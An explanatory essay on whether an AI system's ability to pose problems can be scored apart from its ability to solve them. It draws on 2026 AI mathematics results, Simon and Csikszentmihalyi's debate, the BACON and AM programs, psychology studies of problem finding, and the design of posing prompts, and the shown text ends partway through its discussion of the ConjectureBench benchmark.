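# Can AI Problem-Posing Ability Be Measured Separately from Problem-Solving Ability?

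## Problem posing, problem solving and what separate measurement means

Problem posing is producing a new problem, or reworking a given one, for oneself or others to solve. Teachers do it when they write exams, scientists when they decide what to investigate, and mathematicians when they state conjectures, which are claims they believe but cannot yet prove. Psychologists and mathematics educators have tried to score people on problem posing since at least the 1960s. Developers of artificial intelligence have mostly tested problem solving, usually by giving a system a problem and marking its answer. AI systems now also propose research questions, so whether posing can have its own score, and whether that score would add anything to a solving score, has become a practical question.

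### What the 2026 results in mathematics leave open

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had found a counterexample to the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls the result the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. The model used a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and within days mathematicians had used related techniques on other important problems. This was inventive problem solving, but the model was answering a question that people had posed 80 years earlier.

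In October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased internal model. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) compares the 372 with the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model, which gives a solving rate of about 9%. Measuring problem posing would require counting the problems the model added to the list that mathematicians then found worth attempting.

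The Riemann hypothesis is an even clearer case. Maier (2026) recounts in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Bernhard Riemann formulated it in 1859. It concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. As one of their checks, the communities compared the theorem that Alpöge's files prove with the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and found an exact match. Experts had already vetted that statement, so people had supplied both the question and its formal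 wording. People had also declared the question important. De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the Clay Mathematics Institute named it one of seven million-dollar problems in 2000.

Such results suit what Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, calls the checklist model of mathematics, in which progress means proving items on a list that people drew up. But mathematicians more commonly formulate their own problems than take them from others, according to Silver (1997), in *Fostering Creativity through Instruction Rich in Mathematical Problem Solving and Problem Posing*. Those problems come from attempts to generalize a known result, or arise as smaller questions within a larger one.

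The 2026 record probably contains some problem posing from that last source, since a long proof needs intermediate claims that someone or something has to propose. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) describes the routine version, which is to start from the desired conclusion, suggest a lemma that would deliver it, and see whether known methods can prove the lemma. The models presumably did this often, but nobody scored the intermediate questions, and outsiders can see little of them. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published its prompts, and summaries of the model's attempts, for only ten of the October results.

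Experts have had no score for problem posing to draw on, so they have offered forecasts and impressions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years and would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Cai Yunfeng, an applied mathematician in Beijing, was more doubtful in October. Cai says in the Beijing Daily (北京日报) article *人工智能批量解题?* (2026) that AI can try out conjectures but may not be able to judge which problems deserve study.

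### Posing, finding and solving

Problem solving means reaching an answer or goal for a problem that someone has already stated. Problem posing, in Silver's standard definition, means creating a new problem from a situation or experience, or reformulating a given problem. *A Framework for Research into Students' Problem Posing in School Mathematics*, by Stoyanova and Ellerton, adds Silver's point that people may pose problems before solving starts, during it (by changing a goal or a condition), or afterwards, when a solution suggests further questions.

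A classroom exercise from the same paper illustrates the difference. At a party the doorbell rings ten times. One guest arrives at the first ring, and each later ring brings three more guests than the ring before. Working out that 145 guests came in total is problem solving. A student who is given only the story and asks which ring brought the hundredth guest is posing a problem, and may or may not be able to work out the answer (the ninth).

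Psychologists use the term "problem finding", which stresses the earlier step of noticing and formulating a problem that nobody has presented. The difference between finding and posing matters for measurement, although many writers, including Silver, treat them as near synonyms. The student with the doorbell story poses a problem because a teacher asked for one, whereas someone who remarks, unasked, that an accepted procedure makes no sense has both found and posed a problem. A task that instructs people to "write some problems" therefore doesn't test whether they would notice one unprompted.

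The psychologist Jacob Getzels arranged problems along a range. Presented problems are at one end, where someone else has stated the question and a known method leads to a known answer. Discovered problems are at the other end, where the person has to come up with the question and has no agreed method or answer. For example, a party host who has a recipe for four and twelve people coming faces a presented problem in working out how much rice to buy. If a friend complains that the food always runs out, the host has a problem to work on but no method, so this case falls somewhere in the middle. The host finds a discovered problem when, without any complaint, they notice that guests who come alone spend the evening beside the bookshelf and wonder whether the arrangement of the chairs keeps strangers apart.

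Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's well-known study of art students focused on discovered problems, which people find for themselves rather than being given. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, later argued with Csikszentmihalyi about whether finding a problem is anything more than solving a vaguer one.

The range is not a scale of difficulty. The Riemann hypothesis had no known method and no known answer, so it sits further along the range than the rice, but its wording was as fixed as an exam question's. A system can therefore solve harder and harder problems without ever having to do what the host did with the chairs.

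### Three claims in one phrase

The claim that problem posing can be "measured separately" from problem solving could mean three things. The weakest version, the scoring claim, is that posing can be given its own score. The stronger ranking claim is that this score puts people or models in a different order than a solving score does. The strongest version, the ability claim, is that posing is a distinct ability that can change while solving ability stays the same. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence, as an invented example helps to show. Five AI models take a solving test and a posing test, both marked out of 100. The last two columns show two alternative outcomes of repeating the posing test with new prompts and new raters.

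| Model | Solving | Posing | Posing again, steady case | Posing again, unsteady case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| C | 70 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| E | 50 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The scoring claim needs a rule for turning posed problems into numbers, plus evidence that repeating the measurement would give similar numbers. The second requirement, reliability, can be expressed as a correlation, a figure between −1 and 1 for how closely two sets of scores move together. At 1 they rise together perfectly, at 0 they show no such tendency, and at −1 one falls as the other rises. In the steady case, the two posing columns correlate at 0.9, and only models B and D have traded places. In the unsteady case, the correlation is 0.3, and model C has moved from fourth place to first. A score this unstable mostly reflects which prompts and raters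 happened to be used.

Reliability is easy to get. The number of questions a student writes about the doorbell in ten minutes may well be similar the next week, but it could reflect handwriting speed rather than problem-posing ability.

The ranking claim needs a comparison of the two tests. Solving and posing scores correlate at 0.5 in the table, where model A comes first at solving and third at posing, while E comes last at both. The correlation could be this low because the tests measure fairly different things or because the scores are unreliable. Unreliable scores push any correlation towards zero, since the noise in one set of scores is unrelated to the noise in the other. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the solving test has a reliability of 0.9, the corrected figure in the steady case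 is 0.5 / √(0.9 × 0.9), or about 0.56, and a real difference between the tests remains. In the unsteady case it is 0.5 / √(0.3 × 0.9), or about 0.96, so the observed 0.5 is what one would expect from two tests of nearly the same thing when the posing test is this unreliable.

Discriminant validity is evidence that a test of one ability is not just measuring a different ability. A low correlation between a posing test and a solving test is not enough to establish it. The two tests should cover the same subject matter, because otherwise a model that knows geometry but little algebra will rank differently on them for reasons unrelated to posing. Two posing tests of different design should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a solving test. The sample of models must also be large enough. With five models, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation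 anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.96, so a table of five models could not support a ranking claim.

Showing that posing and solving are separate abilities requires training experiments, because rankings alone can't establish it, however many models they cover. Model D might outrank Model A at posing only because it follows the question-writing instructions more carefully. One experiment would train a model to write better problems and test both skills before and after, to see whether posing improves while solving stays the same. The reverse experiment, which trains solving and checks whether posing changes, matters too.

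A correlation near 1 between posing and solving scores would not refute the ability claim either. Among schoolchildren of different ages, height and vocabulary rise together, but a good teacher can improve a child's vocabulary without making the child taller. Similarly, larger models with more training may be better at both posing and solving, so that the two rankings coincide, even if narrower training could change one score alone.

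The scoring claim can thus hold while the other two fail. For example, a posing score could have a reliability of 0.9 and a corrected correlation with solving close to 1, with no known training that shifts one without the other. The score would be sound, but it would be an indirect measure of how well a model solves problems.

People often assert the ability claim without the evidence it needs. Gangloff, for example, argues that mathematical invention consists of several mechanisms and that strength in one probably does not carry over to the rest. On this view, a single score for mathematical ability "measures the wrong thing", and evaluators should report each mechanism separately. That recommendation is sensible whether or not one accepts the premise, because separate reporting is how to test it. But the argument rests on historical cases, such as the invention of group theory, and on an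 account of how current models work, not on scores. Gangloff describes its central claim as a bet that could lose.

Showing that a posing score is useful also requires criterion validity, which is evidence that the score correlates with an outcome that matters outside the test. Suppose that a year after the test, mathematicians have taken up nine of model B's problems, seven of D's, five of A's, three of C's and one of E's. The original posing scores have a correlation of 1 with these counts, while the solving scores have a correlation of only 0.5. Anyone deciding which model to ask for research questions would then have a reason to look at the posing score. Without such evidence, a score could be reliable and quite unlike the solving score but still useless, as a count of the rare words in each question probably would be.

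The right outcome to measure depends on what the posing is for. In a review of research on what makes a posed problem good, Martin Ferraz et al. (2025) consider four purposes: reformulating a problem to solve it, reformulating one to investigate it, generating new problems, and designing tasks for other people. For an exam question, the outcome might be how well it separates students who understand a topic from those who do not. For a research question, it might be whether anyone learns something by pursuing it. When the purpose of reformulating a problem is to solve the original, the natural outcome is the solution, so a posing score and a solving score will overlap by design.

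## Is posing a problem a kind of solving?

Scoring posing and solving separately makes sense only if they are different abilities. Herbert Simon argued for decades that scientists choose their questions with the same mental processes that people use to solve puzzles, and that discovery therefore needs no theory of its own. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi thought this left out the most important part of creative work. Their disagreement was about how the mind works, so an evaluator has to determine which of their claims apply to test scores.

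### Simon's argument

Simon began with an account of solving, in which a solver needs a way to produce candidate solutions and a test of whether a candidate will do. In the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals, who have to cross a river in a small boat, a candidate is a series of trips and the test is whether everyone reaches the far bank alive. Random candidates rarely pass, so people use heuristic search. They modify candidates they have already tried, using rules of thumb (heuristics) to choose changes that might help. *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* (Simon, Langley and Bradshaw, 1981) calls this a "weak" method because it requires little knowledge of the subject, which also means scientists can use it in areas where nobody knows much yet.

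Many problems have neither a clear test nor a defined set of candidates. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, gives the example of an architect designing a house. The client mentions the size of the family and a budget, but this doesn't settle what would count as a good design, and the possible materials range from wood to ice. The architect works on one part at a time. For the heating, the architect recalls that it must keep the rooms at 70°F when it is −5°F outside, and considers a few fuels. For a while this is a well-structured problem, with a test and a short list of candidates. Later decisions bring up further requirements, some of which may conflict with earlier decisions.

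Simon concluded that no sharp boundary separates well-structured from ill-structured problems. He thought a program could handle both by alternating between ordinary problem solving and retrieving new goals, constraints and options from memory. He also conceded that much of the effort goes into giving problems a structure, and only a fraction into solving them. A benchmark of ready-made problems tests only the solving. But in Simon's example of an architect designing a house, the client has already asked for the house, so the example shows how people reformulate a problem, not where the problem came from.

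Simon (1987), in *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, lists formulating significant problems among the tasks that scientists perform mostly by heuristic search. His main example of where problems come from is his own career. As a student in 1935, he studied how Milwaukee ran its public playgrounds, a topic relevant to his professor's research. Two parts of the administration competed for money, one to maintain the playgrounds and the other to pay activity leaders. Economic theory had taught Simon to expect officials to divide the budget so that the next dollar would do equal good on either side. Nobody seemed to be doing so, and he could not see how anyone could compare the two benefits. He spent the next 52 years on the question this raised, which was how people decide when they cannot do the calculation that the theory requires.

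On this account, knowledge produces an expectation, an observation contradicts it, and the surprise draws attention to something that needs explaining. Simon and Deepak Kulkarni had already written a similar program, KEKADA, which simulated the research strategy of the biochemist Hans Krebs by searching for explanations whenever a result violated its expectations. But Simon admitted to "waving my hands" when he compared it with his own case, since he had not investigated what KEKADA would need to arrive at the Milwaukee question. He was also recalling events from more than fifty years earlier, and using them to illustrate a theory he held. His story makes surprise a plausible source of research questions, but it does not show how often questions arise that way.

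### What BACON and AM started with

Simon's stronger evidence came from working programs. BACON.4, the fourth version of a program that Patrick Langley began, looks for laws in tables of measurements. If two quantities rise together, BACON computes their ratio. If one rises as the other falls, it computes their product. When a column of results is constant, it reports a law. The table shows three of the six planets in BACON's best-known example, where D is a planet's distance from the sun and P is the time the planet takes to complete an orbit.

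| Planet | D (Earth = 1) | P (days) | D/P × 1,000 | D²/P × 1,000 | D³/P² × 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 88.0 | 4.40 | 1.70 | 7.50 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 365.3 | 2.74 | 2.74 | 7.50 |
| Saturn | 9.543 | 10,765.3 | 0.89 | 8.46 | 7.50 |

Distance (D) and period (P) rise together, so BACON takes the ratio D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies them and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. This result is Kepler's third law of planetary motion.

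BACON did the search itself, but people did a good deal of work beforehand. Simon and colleagues chose the columns of data and decided which variables the program should treat as independent. For the law of refraction, which describes how light bends as it passes between media, they supplied the sines of the angles rather than the angles themselves, and the law relates those sines. In chemistry, slightly reordering the independent and dependent variables led the program to a different law. They also set the goal of finding constant quantities in advance. BACON did not have to determine whether planetary distances were worth comparing with orbital periods.

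Douglas Lenat's program AM comes closer to posing. It was designed to find interesting new concepts and conjectures in mathematics, and it could not prove or disprove them. In one experiment it started with about 115 concepts from set theory, such as the union of two sets, and hundreds of rules for making new concepts and judging how interesting they were. AM narrowed a concept if examples of it were very easy to find and broadened it if they were very hard to find. A concept rated higher if it had links to other interesting concepts, led to strong conjectures, or had examples that took some effort to find, but not too much. AM always worked next on the task with the highest rating.

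After about an hour of computing, AM had arrived at the whole numbers and basic arithmetic. It rated division highly, sorted numbers by how many factors they have, and so reached the primes, which have exactly two. It then conjectured that any even number is the sum of two primes (2 is an exception), which mathematicians had long known as Goldbach's conjecture. Later it turned to numbers with unusually many factors for their size, which the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had already studied.

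| | BACON.4 | AM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Tables of chosen variables | About 115 concepts from set theory |
| Goal | Find quantities that stay constant | Find interesting concepts and conjectures |
| Rule for what to pursue | Look for constants and trends | Hundreds of rules for search and interest |
| Left to the program | Which variables to combine | Which concepts to develop and what to conjecture |

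People supplied everything in the first three rows. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that neither program had discovered anything new to science, and that until one did, a critic could say its programmers had unintentionally built in the necessary knowledge. They examined both programs and found little sign of this, but knew of no formal way to check.

AM did part of the posing, since it chose its own conjectures, but its designer, Lenat, chose the standard for judging them. A posing score for AM would therefore partly measure Lenat's taste. The same difficulty arises today if a prompt tells a language model what makes a research question good.

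### Csikszentmihalyi's reply

Simon and Csikszentmihalyi argued about these programs in *New Ideas in Psychology* in 1988. Csikszentmihalyi had written that computer models of creativity leave out emotion, motivation and curiosity, and Simon accused him of "glorifying unreason". *The Systems Model of Creativity* (Csikszentmihalyi, 2014) reprints his reply, *Solving a Problem is Not Finding a New One*.

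He objected, among other things, that BACON finds regularities only in data that its programmers selected because they knew the regularities were there. He wrote that a reasonably bright high school student with the same information could eventually repeat the great discoveries, and that nobody would call the student creative for it. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* reports an experiment in which 14 students received Kepler's data without being told what the numbers were. Four rediscovered Kepler's law and a fifth came very close, using heuristics similar to BACON's.

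Simon, in *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?*, counts this result as evidence that discovery relies on normal thought processes. Csikszentmihalyi could have cited it too, since he had predicted roughly this result. The students showed that ordinary search can find the formula connecting two columns of numbers, but they did not have to think of comparing those columns or suspect that they were related.

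The other main objection concerned motivation. Thousands of researchers presumably knew as much about solving problems as Alexander Fleming, but Fleming took the trouble to inspect his leftover Petri dishes. Csikszentmihalyi argued that to match Fleming, a program would have to choose among vague concerns, turn some into problems it could solve, and be free to refuse the problems that people gave it.

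Simon had raised an alternative the year before. He observed that someone picking wildflowers on a mountain may notice gold without having wanted any, and asked whether the tendency of shiny yellow objects to attract attention might be enough to explain this. If attention is enough, a model should pose good problems whenever its material contradicts its expectations, but if motivation also matters, the model might pass over the same anomalies unless somebody asked it for problems.

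Part of the disagreement was only about words. Csikszentmihalyi quotes Simon as saying that when Krebs took up a new academic post, the problem he had to solve was designing a research program. Almost any act of posing a problem can be described this way, as solving the problem of what to work on. Csikszentmihalyi complained that Simon had extended the definition of problem solving to cover the discovery of new problems. Under the wider definition, posing is a kind of solving, but we can't infer from this whether good solvers are good at posing.

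Csikszentmihalyi suggested that finding and solving problems might require opposite, or at least unrelated, strategies, a suggestion that bears directly on scores. He admitted that there was little hard evidence for this, but he pointed to the many brilliant students who enter graduate school after 17 years of training in solving problems, few of whom ever identify an important new problem for a thesis.

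This observation is weaker than it looks. It includes no comparison with people who are poor at solving, who might do even worse. Graduate schools also select for solving ability, so their students vary less in it than the general population, which would hide much of its effect on finding problems. And important new problems may be scarce, however able the students are.

### From shared mechanism to shared ability

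Even if posing and solving both consist of heuristic search, it doesn't follow that someone will be equally good at both. In Simon's own experiments, he and his colleagues reworded the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, while keeping its structure and legal moves the same. Average solution times differed between versions by as much as 16 to 1. Because these are averages, the same people may have been the fastest on every version. But if rewording a puzzle can change performance this much, a shared search process is a poor guide to how well someone will do at two different tasks.

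People's rankings on the two tasks could also differ because the tasks draw on different knowledge. Simon and colleagues describe experts as recognizing what to do where novices have to search, and this expertise is subject-specific. Someone might know many proof techniques but have little sense of which open questions would be fruitful. AM is an extreme case of the reverse. It used heuristic search, as BACON did, and produced a famous conjecture, yet it would have scored zero on any test of proving theorems. Lenat built it that way, so AM is not evidence of how the two abilities are related in people or language models, but it does show that one general method can support very unequal performance on the two tasks.

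Simon's later advice to scientists suggests that the two abilities partly overlap. Simon wrote in 1995 that a research problem is good if someone would care about the answer and the scientist has some idea of the first steps towards it. A scientist needs some skill at solving to judge the first steps, but also needs to know what interests other people, which a solving test does not measure. Simon counted this advice among the methods that only human scientists could carry out at the time.

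Csikszentmihalyi's position also needs evidence, because calling finding and solving by different names doesn't show that they are different abilities. A child's marks in addition, for example, usually predict their marks in subtraction well. If finding and solving required unrelated strategies, the correlation between good tests of each should be near 0, and if they required opposite strategies, it should be negative. A high correlation would therefore count against his suggestion. It would not confirm Simon's theory, which fits a low correlation equally well because it describes the process that people share, not how much each person knows about posing or solving.

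## Choosing a task that elicits problems

Scoring posed problems first requires a posing task, meaning the instructions and material that get a person or model to produce problems. A task that supplies a topic, some data and a half-finished question leaves little to find, but without any material, a person or model may take a long time to produce a problem. Psychologists and teachers have tried many tasks between these extremes. Their results suggest that scores from different tasks often reflect different things, even when researchers call all of them problem finding.

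### The art students and the 27 objects

In the 1960s, Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels wanted to observe people finding problems, and they chose drawing because an observer can follow a picture from the blank sheet onwards. Their participants were 31 male students in the last two years of a leading art school in Chicago. One at a time, the students entered a studio with two tables, one empty and the other holding 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, a gearshift, a velvet hat and an antique book. Each student moved some objects to the empty table, arranged them and drew them, while an observer took notes and photographs.

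*Problem finding in art*, a teaching page from the Dutch arts university HKU, quotes instructions that let students choose and arrange the objects as they pleased and take as long as they wanted. Sawyer's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* describes a one-hour limit, but Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels reported no limit in their 1971 paper. The assignment was a presented problem in one respect, since the researchers had asked for a still life, but each student had to find a picture worth making out of the objects.

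The researchers scored three behaviours before the student began to draw and three afterwards. Five well-known artists and critics then rated the drawings for originality, craftsmanship and overall value, without knowing who had made them. The last two columns show how each behaviour correlated with two of those ratings.

| Behaviour | Basis of the score | Originality | Craftsmanship |
|---|---|---|---|
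| *Before drawing* | | | |
| Handling objects | Number of objects touched | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Unusual choices | How rarely other students chose the same objects | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Examining objects | Feeling their weight or texture, looking through the prism, folding the hat | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| *While drawing* | | | |
| Late structure | Share of the time that passed before the final composition appeared | 0.08 | −0.18 |
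| Changes of approach | Switching paper or medium, rearranging the objects | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Departures from the arrangement | Moving objects on the page, leaving some out, adding imaginary ones | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels also combined the three pre-drawing behaviours into one score, giving students a point for each behaviour on which they were above the median. This score correlated at 0.54 with originality, 0.40 with overall value and 0.28 with craftsmanship. Craftsmanship is the study's closest equivalent to a solving score, so this is some evidence that exploring goes with originality more than with technical skill. If the true correlations with originality and craftsmanship were equal, a gap this large would occur only about 2% of the time.

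But the judges often disagreed. Their combined ratings had a reliability of 0.69 for originality and 0.58 for craftsmanship, and one judge equated originality with "honesty". The two ratings correlated at 0.76. Correcting for unreliability gives 0.76 / √(0.69 × 0.58), or about 1.2, but a true correlation cannot exceed 1. Judges who liked a drawing probably rated it higher on both. Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels tried to remove the overlap statistically, which raised the correlation with originality to 0.67 and made the one with craftsmanship slightly negative. But when ratings overlap this much, the adjusted correlations depend on the small differences that remain between them.

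Two of the behaviours also overlap with the outcome. Adding imaginary objects raised a student's score for departures and probably made the drawing look more original to the judges, which would account for part of the 0.61 correlation. The same goes for choosing unusual objects. Handling and examining the objects are better evidence, because the judges saw only the finished drawings.

The 1971 paper measured late structure directly, and the table shows that it correlated only 0.08 with originality. This is surprising because Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi (1984), in *Encontrar problemas y creatividad*, a translated chapter of their 1976 book, write that students who settled on a problem early made less original drawings than those who kept it open. Sawyer's account emphasizes the same contrast.

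According to Sawyer, the researchers traced 27 of the students five years after graduation and asked about gallery shows, sales and whether they still made art. Those who had worked in a problem-finding style were far more successful, and eight of the eleven students who had done the least problem finding had left art altogether.

After 18 years, the results were less clear. Some of the most promising students were teaching, selling real estate or remodelling houses, and one was a plumbing contractor. Women in the wider research project had scored higher than the men on creativity tests and received better ratings from their teachers, yet none of them was exhibiting, while at least half a dozen men were becoming established. Csikszentmihalyi concluded that creative success also depends on how a person's field receives their work. Career success is therefore weak evidence for whether a posing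 score is valid, unless the people compared had similar opportunities.

The correlation of 0.54 comes from 31 students, so the true value could plausibly be as low as about 0.23 or as high as about 0.75. All of the students had made it through three years at a competitive school. Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels left open whether the result would hold in mathematics or science. HKU's page mentions one extension, a 1985 study in which Moore found that a problem-finding style predicted more original compositions by middle-school pupils.

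The study also leaves open whether exploring is an ability or a style of working. The researchers recorded only what students chose to do, so a capable student who preferred to plan in his head would have scored low. A researcher testing ability would tell every student to explore thoroughly and then compare what they found. Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels themselves warned against concluding that touching many objects causes originality.

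### Asking for problems outright

Patricia Arlin's 1974 study, which Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi describe, came closer to a posing test than the study of art students did, because the art students never had to put a problem into words. Arlin showed 60 people a collection of objects and asked them to pose questions about it. Each person posed between 2 and 31 questions, and the average quality of a person's questions ranged from 1.4 to 4.7 on a six-point scale from simple to complex.

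Other psychologists used no objects and asked people to list problems from their own lives. An item might be "Write down as many problems as you can that students face at your school." This tests whether people can recall and describe difficulties, but a student at a badly run school has more to write about. Hypothesis tasks give people a finding, such as that children who eat breakfast get better marks, and ask for possible explanations. Each explanation suggests something to investigate, but the test's author has already noticed the pattern and decided that it needs explaining. Researchers use many terms for what such tasks measure, and Abdulla (2016), in *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Problem Finding*, asks whether and how those terms differ.

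In *Problem Discovery, Divergent Thinking, and the Creative Process*, Runco and Okuda (1988) tried to isolate problem finding by comparing two versions of the same task. They gave tests of divergent thinking, which ask for many varied responses to an open prompt, to 29 teenagers on a summer programme in mathematics and science. In one test, the teenagers first answered three presented items, such as naming things that move on wheels, and then a "discovered" item, in which they chose their own category and listed examples of it. They averaged 25.3 ideas for their own categories and 15.9 for the supplied ones. Tests about uses for objects and similarities between objects gave the same pattern.

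Scores on the presented and discovered items correlated at only 0.32 on average, which Runco and Okuda took as evidence that the discovered items involve a distinct problem-finding skill. But they counted the ideas students listed and did not judge the categories students chose. The instructions invited students to "choose something to make thinking of ideas easy". Someone who chose "animals" would outscore someone who chose "things that are safer when broken", though the second category is arguably the more interesting problem. The discovered items also had a reliability of only 0.53, which would have lowered the correlation regardless of what those items measured.

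The discovered items did help predict how many creative activities the students reported, from setting up experiments to publishing poems. They accounted for 9% of the variation beyond what the presented items explained. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers weighted the activities to fit the test scores of the same 29 students. The researchers also acknowledged that their items were not entirely discovered, since the instructions specified what kind of task to define.

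Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi doubted that a general aptitude test for problem finding was feasible, because they thought finding problems depends on sensitivity to a particular field and deep knowledge of it. A problem-posing test in one subject avoids this difficulty, and mathematics teachers have developed several.

### One party in three formats

Stoyanova and Ellerton classify posing tasks by how much the student receives. A free situation gives little more than a setting or a purpose, such as writing a problem for a competition. A semi-structured situation gives an unfinished structure to complete, and a structured situation builds on a specific problem. The researchers tried all three over a year with 40 mathematically able students in Perth, Australia. In one of their examples, guests arrive at a party, and each time the doorbell rings, three more enter than the time before. A teacher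 can show the difference between the formats by adapting this example to each one.

| Format | What the student receives | What the student supplies | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | "Make up a problem about guests arriving at a party." | Quantities, pattern and question | Twelve guests all shake hands with one another. How many handshakes are there? (66) |
| Semi-structured | "The doorbell rings ten times, and more guests arrive each time. Complete the story and make up a problem." | Pattern and question | One guest comes first, and the number doubles with each ring. Which ring brings the 200th guest? (The eighth) |
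| Structured | The full story and the problem of how many guests came in total, with the instruction "Pose another problem." | A new question or a change to the story | How many guests arrived at the last ring? (28) |

The free version gives students the most choice, but it is also the easiest to answer from memory, because handshake problems appear in many textbooks. The structured version is harder to answer from memory, but a student can satisfy it by changing ten rings to eleven.

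The mathematics educators Stephen Brown and Marion Walter developed a procedure for changing a problem, known as "what if not". The student lists the features of the starting problem, picks one and asks what would happen if it were not so. The student then poses and analyses a question about the altered situation.

One feature of the party is that nobody leaves. Suppose instead that one guest leaves after every ring. The number of guests in the house is then 0, 3, 9, 18, 30 and so on, and a student might ask why it is always a multiple of three. The reason is that the net gain starts at zero and grows by three with each ring. If two guests leave after every ring, the story is impossible, because only one guest has arrived after the first ring.

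The procedure produces many candidates, but telling the question about multiples of three from the story that breaks down requires some solving. The procedure also does part of the posing, because a student told to follow it doesn't have to think of questioning the premises.

In *Assessment through mathematical problem-posing*, Bos and Kuijpers tested how much the format matters. They gave 20 high-achieving Dutch students, aged 15 and 16, situations involving probability, such as a factory that sells soaps in three colours with varying weights. Eleven students had to pose three problems about each situation. The other nine received a starting problem for each situation and had to pose two more.

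| | Without a starting problem | With a starting problem |
|---|---|---|
| Problems posed | 53 | 33 |
| Low complexity | 68% | 48.5% |
| High complexity | 4% | 15.2% |
| Solvable | 94.3% | 69.7% |

Students given a starting problem wrote more complex problems, but also more that could not be solved as written. Part of the difference in complexity may arise because students without a starting problem could ask for a routine calculation, such as the variance, whereas the others already had a routine question in front of them and had to think of something else. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it appears, because Bos and Kuijpers treated the problems as independent in their tests, although each student wrote several.

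If the pattern holds, an evaluator who rewards complexity will get higher scores with a starting problem, and one who rewards solvability will get higher scores without one. Bos and Kuijpers preferred the starting problem for classroom assessment, partly because unsolvable problems can reveal what a student has misunderstood. They compared two groups of students, so they could not determine whether the same people would do best in both formats. An evaluator would need to know this before treating the formats as tests of one ability.

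### How much an AI prompt leaves to find

Anyone testing how well an AI model poses research questions must choose how to word the prompt. Here are four versions of a task about earthworms and crops.

| Prompt | Example | What the evaluator has done | What remains for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field name | "Propose a research question in soil ecology." | Chosen a field | Choose a topic, notice a gap and formulate a question |
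| Set of papers | "Propose a question that these ten papers on earthworms and crop yields leave open." | Chosen a topic and gathered evidence | Notice a gap and formulate a question |
| Problem to vary | "Do earthworms raise wheat yields in clay soil? Propose a related question." | Found and formulated a question | Choose what to change |
| No request for problems | "Plot worm counts against wheat yields for these 40 fields." | Chosen the data and set a different job | Notice that something needs explaining and decide to raise it |

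Giving a model only the name of a field resembles the free format, giving it a set of papers resembles the semi-structured format, and giving it a problem to vary resembles the structured format. As with the handshakes, the most open prompt does not guarantee the most problem finding. A model that receives only "soil ecology" can repeat a question from a paper in its training data. A model that receives a set of papers can copy a question from them, because papers often end with suggestions for further research. An evaluator could remove those suggestions and use papers published after the model was trained.

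Selecting the papers is also a substantial part of finding a problem. If two of the ten report opposite effects of earthworms, whoever chose them has already done much to expose the conflict. The evaluator could make the task harder by hiding the same two papers among a thousand others. When a model is given an existing problem to vary, even the topic and form of the question are fixed, and the model can simply replace clay with sand.

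The prompt without a request comes closest to problem finding in the psychologists' sense. Suppose that across 38 of the fields, yields rise with the number of worms, but the two fields with the most worms have the worst harvests. A model might only draw the graph, or it might also ask what happened in those two fields. To score this fairly, the evaluator would need many such jobs, including some where nothing is odd. Otherwise a model that raises a question about everything would get the highest score.

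A model that doesn't mention the anomaly may have missed it, or may have detected it and kept to the assigned task. Running the same data again with the instruction "Propose a question about these fields" would help distinguish these cases. If the model asks about the two fields only when told to propose a question, it can find the problem but doesn't do so by default. The art study left this distinction between ability and style open. The distinction also bears on Csikszentmihalyi's disagreement with Simon about whether finding problems takes motivation as well as attention.

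An evaluator could also copy the art study more directly by counting the files an AI agent opens before it states a question, but that count alone would be a poor measure of ability. Adding "look at everything first" to the prompt would probably raise the count without improving the question.

### When the conjecture is the answer

Some tasks that sound like problem-posing test problem-solving instead. *Conjecturing* (Sivakumar, Borchert and colleagues, 2025) presents ConjectureBench as the first benchmark of how well language models make conjectures. It contains 457 mathematics problems, most of them from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The paper defines conjecturing as "generating candidate solutions for well-posed problems", so the model receives a question and has to answer it.

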